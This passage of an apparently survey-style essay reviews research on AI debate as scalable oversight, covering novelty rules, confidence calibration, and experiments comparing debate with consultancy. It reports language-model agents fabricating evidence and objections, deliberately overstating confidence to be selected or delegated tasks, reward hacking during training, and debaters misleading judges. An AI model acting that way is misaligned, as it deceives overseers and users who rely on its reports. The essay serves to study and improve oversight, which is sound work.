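The main argument against a novelty rule is that a debater can run out of true arguments but not false ones. A critic with two good objections in a four-round debate would have to find two more. If it invents them, it may mislead the judge or damage its own credibility. The critics in Gould and colleagues' experiments lost the judge's trust by inventing objections. Training critics to win can make fabrication worse.

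Chen and colleagues found fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in competitive debates about whether a model's response contained a mistake. In consensus debates, the agents tended to copy one another almost word for word. Competitive debates also got worse with more rounds. On grade-school mathematics, their accuracy fell from 88.4% with a budget of four model calls to 47.4% with eight. None of these debates strictly required new reasoning in every turn, but such a rule would add to the pressure to invent something.

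The rule can also stop an honest debater from repeating a point that its opponent has ignored. If a critic shows that a calculation counts some numbers twice, and the proposer responds by changing the subject, the critic's best move is to raise the double counting again. A workable rule needs an exception for unanswered points. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instead tells debaters that any argument they fail to answer counts as conceded. The critic then doesn't need to repeat itself, provided the judge remembers what went unanswered.

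New claims in the last turn cause another problem, because the opponent can't reply. For this reason, many forms of competitive debate have nearly the opposite rule, and speakers may use their final rebuttals only to develop or answer arguments already made. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* uses a related but less strict rule. A reply to an early argument counts for less if the debater saves it for the final speech, which discourages debaters from holding replies back until the opponent can't respond.

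A structured debate could combine both approaches by requiring new reasoning in every round except the last, then limiting closing turns to comparing and answering existing points. Adding another reply wouldn't solve the problem of unanswered arguments, since someone always speaks last. Under this restriction, though, a debater that finds a decisive flaw just before its closing turn has to leave it out unless the supervisor extends the debate.

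Another option is to let a debater say that it has nothing to add. The closest support comes from Chen and colleagues' collaborative protocol, which prompts debaters to supply missing information and accept correct points from the other side. Over ten runs, it scored 12 to 37 points higher than their competitive protocol on F2, a variant of the F1 score that gives extra weight to finding every error. This comparison can't isolate the effect of letting debaters concede, because the collaborative protocol also added checks on quotations and prompted debaters to look for weaknesses in their own claims. The judge was also the same model as one of the debaters, and the protocol relied on prompts to make the debaters cooperate.

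A supervisor can't count on that cooperation when training debaters to win. Under Kenton and colleagues' vote-share reward, a critic that raises no objection to a right answer will probably get nothing. If it invents an objection that wins one vote in ten, it gets 0.1. Critics would therefore rarely use the option to pass unless false objections carried a penalty, which requires someone to recognise them.

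Debaters also must not be able to pass to avoid a difficult challenge. One possible rule is that a debater may pass only if it has answered every open objection, and that the debate ends when both sides pass. Chang and Chang similarly recommend stopping once further exchange brings only repeated arguments or very little new evidence. The judge would still have to decide which objections remained open.

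*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* uses a novelty instruction in an experiment on how often models repeat themselves. No one seems to have tested whether such a rule makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. Researchers could test this by running the same debaters and judge on the same questions under three conditions: no novelty rule, a strict rule, and a rule that lets debaters pass. They would need to keep the debates equal in length and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because a strict rule might help critics catch more errors but also push them to attack correct answers.

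## Recording confidence from round to round

A new argument helps only if it moves someone towards the right answer. Asking for probabilities after every round shows which rounds changed someone's mind, and by how much. To interpret this record, a supervisor needs to know which person or model gave the probabilities and what claim they refer to.

### Whose confidence, and in what

A debater can report how likely its answer is to be right, or how likely the debater is to win. When the supervisor assigns the positions, a debater defending a false answer may report a low chance of being right but a high chance of winning. A debater can also rate a peer's answer, and the judge can rate each side's.

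The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Another is to use the probabilities the model gives each token as it writes. Lin and Hooi multiply the probabilities of the *n* tokens in the final answer and take the *n*th root, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684 and the confidence is its cube root, 0.88.

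The two methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reading the probabilities of the digits that a model might write when it states its confidence. If a model has a 60% probability of writing a number in the 0.90s and a 40% probability of writing one in the 0.70s, its confidence is 0.87, the weighted average of the midpoints of the two ranges.

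Repeated sampling means putting the same question to a model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Kenton and colleagues do this with their judge's votes.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret in a debate. Once a debater has written a page arguing for 37, it will almost certainly write "37" at the end, however weak the argument. If the supervisor assigned the answer, a high probability may show only that the model is following instructions. Repeated sampling has a similar problem, because a model that always makes the same mistake looks certain.

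Designers use debaters' stated confidence to weight their answers, decide whether to hold a debate and when to stop it, and audit the debate afterwards. In 2018, Irving and colleagues also suggested requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. An honest debater could then mention uncertain evidence without losing the debate over it. However, Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

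### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. If *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then over *N* answers

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group *b* contains *n_b* answers,

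$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose three debaters each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Debater | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five, 60% on five | 3 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.200 |

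Debater A is overconfident by 30 percentage points on half the questions, which gives an ECE of 0.15. B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only C's confidence levels help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Unlike ECE, the Brier score reflects this difference, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a confidence record is useful.

Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favoured stated numbers, another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favoured agreement between samples. It also shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers make the comparison, even for the same answers. The ranking can also depend on language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated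 on multiple-choice questions in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

The confidence figures that small models give are often nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the format and wording of the request affect calibration, and that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence. A supervisor would therefore need to check calibration for each model, task and prompt.

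### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* tested whether debaters become more realistic about their chances as they hear the other side. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After every round, each debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

Only one side can win, so the bets of two well-calibrated debaters should average 50% over many debates. The average was 72.9% at the start and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more.

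Models were overconfident even when they debated copies of themselves, where neither side had an advantage in ability. Their average bet rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average bet started there but still rose to 57.1%. Prompting them to consider how they might lose reduced their overconfidence.

The study had no reliable verdicts, so it can't show which debaters were overconfident or whether the bets predicted who would win. It can still show that the bets were too high overall. If both debaters say 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36 whoever wins, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

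Confidence in an answer can also rise without good reason in consensus debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model debate difficult questions for three rounds. On arithmetic, copies of Ministral 8B ended with an average stated confidence of 98.1% but an accuracy of 14.4%. Copies that revised their answers alone were just as confident but had an accuracy of 37.3%. Some of this difference may come from a length limit that cut off answers, a problem the researchers found when testing this model.

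Debate also made confidence less informative. For all three models and both sets of questions, the gap in confidence between right and wrong agents was smaller after debate than after revising alone. For Ministral on arithmetic, the gap was 1.9 points after debate and 5.9 after revising alone.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), a model usually became much more confident when it changed its answer after hearing its opponent, and it did not become less confident when it kept its answer. The prompts told both models to be confident, which probably exaggerated the effect. But with this pattern, confidence scores would make a debate look productive whatever its outcome.

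Human judges can be overconfident too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Debate may still be better than the usual alternative, since *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judging claims about COVID-19 were better calibrated after a debate than after consultancy.

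### Sharing calibrated confidence

If raw confidence is misleading, a system can correct it before other debaters see it. Lin and Hooi do this in ConfMAD, their method of three-round consensus debate. They prompt each debater to pay special attention to the other's confidence.

One of their corrections, Platt scaling, turns a raw score *s* into

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The designer chooses *A* and *B* so that *p* matches how often the model was right on a separate set of questions with known answers. Each model gets its own correction, so 80% from one should mean the same as 80% from the other.

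When GPT-4o mini debated Llama 3.1 70B on general-knowledge questions, using calibrated token probabilities as confidence scores raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.3%. Part of the gain came from how disagreements were settled. ConfMAD chose the more confident debater's answer, while the system without confidence scores chose at random. Most of the gain came from the debate, since the debaters' own final answers improved from an average of 78.3% to 82.4%. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so the gain over simply using the better model was only 1.3 percentage points.

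On arithmetic, Phi-4 was more accurate working alone, at 76.0%, than in any version of the debate with GPT-4o mini. Calibration helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the two models debated general knowledge using token probabilities, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. In cases where they disagreed after their first exchange, the right model was the more confident one only 27% of the time without calibration, but 57% of the time with Platt scaling. On arithmetic, another correction, which replaces each score with the past accuracy of answers with similar scores, lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 67.5%.

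ConfMAD did much worse in a later test with other models. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* tested it on five tasks with pairs of open-weight models, allowing one exchange. Using token probabilities, ConfMAD scored 3.4 to 7.9 points below the better single model on four tasks covering reading comprehension, hate speech and people's stances on issues. It scored 4.1 points above the better single model on college-level questions. Ordinary debate without confidence scores came within 0.3 points of these results on every task, so sharing confidence made almost no difference.

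Debaters may simply not know what to do with each other's numbers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* therefore trains them both to state confidence and to use it. After each answer, a debater with confidence *w* receives a reward proportional to

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before scaling, a debater that says 90% loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. A separate reward for correct answers encourages it to give more weight to peers whose confidence is justified.

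The researchers tested this with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, starting from a deliberately varied set of answers. Average accuracy across six tests was 1.7 points higher than a majority vote for Qwen and 2.4 points higher for Llama. Some of this gain came from the varied starting answers and from training on correctness. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 points higher for Llama than in a version that had both of these but no confidence reward.

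This is some of the best evidence that sharing confidence can help, but it comes from small models trained with rewards for correct answers. The researchers also saw reward hacking during training. Like ConfMAD, the method needs questions with known answers, which limits its use on tasks a supervisor can't check.

### When agreement should raise confidence

Suppose two debaters answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers were equally likely beforehand. Both say yes with 80% confidence. If each is calibrated and their errors are independent, the combined confidence should be

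$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

The numerator is the chance that both are right, and the denominator is that chance plus the chance that both are wrong. If one debater copied the other, its agreement adds no evidence and the right figure is still 0.8, but the transcript may look the same as if the two had reasoned independently.

Log-odds make it easier to deal with cases in between. The log-odds of a probability *c* are log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* adds the two debaters' log-odds, multiplies the total by a discount *w*, and converts the result back to a probability. In the example:

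| Discount *w* | Combined confidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | Independent debaters |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | Partly repeated evidence |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | One debater copies the other |

The researchers chose *w* using questions with known answers, across 30 pairs of models and several versions of their method. In 118 of 120 cases, *w* was below 1, and its median was 0.65. On average, then, agreement between debaters was closer to copying than to independent confirmation.

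The method also selects which answers to combine. Each debater answers alone, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The method keeps the new answer only if its log-odds have risen by more than a threshold learned from past questions. If the two debaters still disagree, the method chooses the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds from its log-odds before applying the discount. If one debater were 90% confident and the other 80%, the resulting confidence would be 69% without a discount and 63% with one.

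Discounting reduced expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, but it didn't change which answers the system chose. A single discount is an average across questions, so it doesn't show whether the debaters reasoned separately on a particular one.

Repetition across rounds needs discounting too. If two debaters each say "80%" three times, adding all six numbers gives 99.98%.

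### Debating only the uncertain cases

A system can also use confidence to decide which questions are worth debating. Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *From Argument Components to Graphs* on student essays, where the task was to decide whether one statement supported another, attacked it or did neither. A model first estimated the probability of each label. If its top estimate was high enough, the system accepted that label. Otherwise, two debaters each argued for one of the two most likely labels over two rounds, and a stronger model judged.

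| Method | Share of cases debated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0% | 0.562 |
| Stronger model alone | 0% | 0.578 |
| Debate if confidence is 70% or lower | 14% | 0.585 |
| Debate if confidence is 75% or lower | 48% | 0.571 |
| Debate every case | 100% | 0.561 |

Debating the least certain 14% of cases helped slightly, but debating every case was no better than not debating. The evidence is weak because the researchers picked the 70% threshold by comparing results on the test data, and because only 42 of the 2,407 cases were attacks, so a few of them could change the ranking.

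The potential benefit is larger on other tasks. Fan, Yoon and Ji (*iMAD*, 2026) measured how often debate corrected or spoiled a single model's answers on six sets of questions. On grade-school mathematics, debate corrected the answers to 19.1% of the questions and spoiled the answers to 14.0%. Debating every question raised accuracy from the single model's 71.3% to 76.4%, but a perfect rule for choosing which questions to debate would have raised it to 90.4%.

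Confidence alone did not reliably identify those questions, because wrong answers often had high confidence, sometimes higher than right ones. Fan and colleagues instead prompt the model to answer, argue against its own answer and give its confidence in both sides. A small classifier then checks the text for signs of hesitation, using 41 features such as hedging words. This reduced token use by up to 92% and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%.

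Debating only the answers a model is unsure of is riskier in oversight, because the most important errors may be ones the model states confidently. A model could also avoid scrutiny by claiming to be certain. The supervisor could use another model's confidence to decide which answers to debate, and include a random sample of the confident ones.

### When overstating confidence pays

Miscalibration can be deliberate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success and reports it to the user as high or low. The user finds out how well the agent performs only after giving it the task.

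Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user expects honesty, the agent can bluff safely, because a failure after a confident report looks like bad luck and doesn't hurt the agent's reputation for honesty. When the researchers had a language model play the agent and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

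It helps only partly to know that the agent exaggerates. Its reports eliminated 68% of the gains available from delegating tasks, and 71% of that loss was due to information the reports no longer contained. Similarly, if every debater always reports 95% confidence, a judge can disregard the numbers but can't recover what the debaters knew.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for stating its true belief. The Brier score and the log reward above are both proper. If a debater believes it is right with probability *q* but reports *r*, its expected Brier penalty is

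$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, so lying adds (*r* − *q*)² to the expected penalty. This is small for small lies. For example, claiming 80% instead of 70% adds only 0.01, so the lie is worth telling if it raises the debater's chance of winning a reward of 1 by more than one percentage point.

Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of stated confidence adds 4 points to a debater's chance of winning. The debater then does best to overstate its confidence by 20 points if the Brier penalty has a weight of 1, and still by 2 points if the weight is 10.

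In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models. A coordinator selected the two most confident of six agents, which gave the agents a reason to exaggerate. When rewarded only for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 22 points on average, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

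Cancelling the benefit of being selected worked much better, reducing agents' average misstatement from 32.5 points to 0.7 when they could also see the expected payoff of each possible report. Zhou and colleagues' mechanism also deducts from each agent's payoff any loss its selection causes the others. The misstatement was slightly larger, at 1.4 points, but fewer agents crossed the cutoff. Neither method requires checking every answer, because random audits with larger rewards give the same incentive on average.

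A debate can't use this remedy directly, because the reward for winning motivates debaters to find flaws. But the supervisor can hide a debater's confidence report from the judge and the opponent so that it can't affect the verdict. The debater then has no reason to exaggerate in order to win, and a proper scoring rule can reward an honest report. Irving and colleagues' idea of letting opponents attack overstated points suits public reports better, and it needs no answer key. Prover-estimator debate formalises something similar by rewarding the prover for showing that a probability is wrong.

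The judge's incentives are simpler, since it has nothing to gain from either side winning. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges gave a probability after every turn, and a proper scoring rule set their reward based on the final probability. Under this rule, they had no reason to mislead the debaters about their own beliefs in earlier rounds.

### What an overseer can learn

If the supervisor scores a debater's private confidence reports against the judge's verdict, this encourages the debater to predict whether it will win, including by fooling the judge. Scoring the reports against the truth instead encourages the debater to say whether it is right, but the supervisor then needs known answers for at least a random sample of questions.

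An overseer could ask each debater to estimate both its chance of winning and its chance of being right. Estimates of 80% for winning and 30% for being right would imply that the debater expects to mislead the judge. None of the studies above collected both estimates from debaters trained to win, so it is not known whether such debaters would report the difference honestly.

A debater whose predictions are scored against the verdict can make them more accurate by losing on purpose. With a Brier score, this never raises the debater's expected total score as long as the weight on the penalty for inaccurate predictions is no greater than the reward for winning.

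Some checks on recorded confidence don't require knowing the correct answer. If two opponents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to far more than 100%, at least one is overconfident. If the judge's confidence jumps after a turn that added no evidence, the overseer can reread that turn.

Token probabilities may provide a check that debaters can't manipulate as easily as the confidence they state. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini played a proposer and a critic in debates about how to score essays. Another model flagged serious failures in their reasoning, such as invented evidence. In pairs of responses where only one had such a failure, token probabilities identified the flawed response about 80% of the time for the proposer but only 63% for the critic.

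These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tried several ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best. The critic's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the proposer's through most of a response, so an overseer who used the same threshold for both would flag critics more often, even when their reasoning was sound.

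## What the judge can see and check

A judge facing an information gap may need only one piece of evidence. For example, a judge who hasn't read a story can't say why a character left home, but a single quotation may answer the question. A capability gap is harder to close, because a judge who can't follow a computer program learns little from seeing more of it.

Supervisors of very capable models will probably face both kinds of gap. Most of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments with an information gap, which is easier to create because researchers only have to hide a text from the judge. The benefit of debate shrinks and sometimes disappears when the judge sees everything the debaters see.

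### Judges with too little time to read

The first of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

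The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. On the largest group of questions, adding extracts raised their accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%). In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to distrust and ignore the arguments.

The two writers had not replied to each other, so rebuttals might have helped the judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding counter-arguments. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after they read the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be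 due to chance. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

These judges differed from the writers only in how much time they had. They could look for the answer themselves, and they had the best evidence whether or not they read the arguments. Reading the arguments also took some of their time.

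### Judges who never see the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop.

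Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. The most common fault in debates was that the honest side used its evidence poorly, which happened in 46% of those with wrong verdicts. More skilled debaters might avoid this, but they would also be harder to beat when arguing dishonestly. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates.

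When GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human experts in each round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It also argued poorly for wrong answers, so an opponent added little protection. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended a right one. When human consultants defended a wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

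Judges' scores in this experiment also show how little some of them learned. Judges lost points for misplaced confidence and for each extra round, and one who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancies and both GPT-4 settings. In every setting except human debate, judges would have scored higher on average by stopping immediately at 50%.

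Debate regained its advantage when the model debaters were better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model that couldn't see the story to pick the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and had the same total limit of 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
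|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging with no help and judging after reading the story. People who could question the debaters after each round did no better than people who only read the finished transcript. The human judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

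### Persuasion and verified quotations

Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They created 20 debaters from four models by varying how many candidate arguments each produced and whether it revised them after criticism. They used a tournament to rate each debater's persuasiveness, then measured the judge's accuracy when each debated a copy of itself on a separate set of questions.

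In debates, selecting more persuasive arguments helped the honest side more. In consultancy, it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

This is encouraging because measuring persuasiveness doesn't require an answer key. If the pattern held in training, a supervisor could reward debaters for winning and get more accurate verdicts. But Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training any debaters on the verdicts, and their models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have made it harder for them to argue for false answers.

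The quotation tool probably explains much of debate's success in this experiment. It marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Compared with debates that included both arguments and quotations, accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues showed the judge only the arguments and rose substantially when they showed only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side, which fits the 2022 finding that extracts were useful and arguments were not.

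Without quotation checks, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. Verification doesn't stop a debater from quoting selectively, but its opponent can quote what was left out. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Some disputes have no obvious equivalent. For example, a tool can confirm that a medical paper contains a sentence, but not that the trial it describes was well designed.

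### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters saw the same question and the same two possible answers. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

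Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. On the tasks with a hidden article, it also beat a harder baseline, the judge answering without help, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. If a supervisor can give the judge the source, that is likely to work better than having debaters quote from it.

On the five text tasks without a hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

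| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most relevant to oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Those rows show a small benefit or none. They suggest that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to assess debates, so training judges for the task might improve the results.

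Debaters' persuasiveness also mattered less when no text was hidden from the judge. A judge who can work on the question directly depends less on what the debaters choose to reveal. On the hidden-article tasks, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as they had for Khan and colleagues, but the effect was smaller. On the other text tasks, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much.

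### Why assigned sides flatter debate

In the consultancies described so far, half of the assigned answers were wrong, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. This is a reasonable test of how a judge handles a dishonest consultant, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* presents it as a worst case for RLHF. But if the consultant were a model that answered most questions correctly and defended its own answers, the same judge would be right most of the time.

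Part of debate's advantage over this kind of consultancy also comes simply from the judge hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges of hard questions were right 56.7% of the time after an ordinary consultancy, 62.0% after reading a separate case for each answer, and 65.7% after a debate. Judges made more than half of the nine-point gain without either side replying to the other.

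Switching to open consultancy can reverse a comparison between consultancy and debate even if the judge behaves the same way. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones after a consultancy, but 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones after a debate.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 50% of the defended answers are right | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 84% of the defended answers are right | 78.8% | 76.8% |
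| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 questions if 84% are right | 128 | 64 |

Debate is ahead by 15 points when the researchers assign the sides and behind by 2 when the speaker chooses a side, although it still halves the number of wrong answers the judge accepts.

Kenton and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they reused their existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. For debates, they treated the debater with Gemini's preferred answer as having chosen its side. The chosen answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

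In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less accurate when the chosen answer was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, the judge was no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and was less accurate on the hidden-article tasks. Catching more wrong answers may be worth that loss to a supervisor who plans to use verdicts as rewards.

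The comparison still put debate at a disadvantage, because the second debater always had to oppose the first. When the first was right, the judge heard an argument for a wrong answer that no debater would have chosen to make. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they chose the same one.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues made this change in their 2026 experiments. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. In the full debate, both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. In the matching open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem and solution in both cases, so there is no information gap.

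The code problems came from 976 programming-competition tasks in CodeContests+, and hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The table shows the five pairings of debater and judge. Its last column gives the wrong solutions that the judge accepted, as a share of all the judge's verdicts.

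| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong approvals, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
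| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this estimate more reliable. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

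Macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge spreads its verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong", so plain accuracy is a useful second measure. Accuracy rose by about 7 points for the first pairing and 11 for each of the next two. In these three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. Adding a second consultant with its own solution, tested on the two Qwen pairings, did not produce this improvement, so the larger pairing's gain did not come from extra computation alone.

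A large gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not guarantee that debate would help. Debate didn't help with the smaller Qwen debater, which solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, but it helped a lot with the larger one, which solved only 8.5 points more than its judge. Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of trusting it.

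### Does the critic know something the judge doesn't?

Elasky and colleagues tested the first condition by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with that of a judge that saw only the solution. Debate helped the pairings in which the critic clearly outscored the judge. The critic scored slightly lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pairing.

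The critics in both of these pairings, as in all the others, were still better at checking solutions than at producing them. That difference doesn't help a judge who can check solutions as well as the critic can, though it is a common reason for expecting critics to help supervisors.

Changing only the judge shows most clearly how much the critic's lead matters. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from their first pairing to a stronger judge, the same model that had played the debaters. They also tried both judges with the simpler prompt.

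| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

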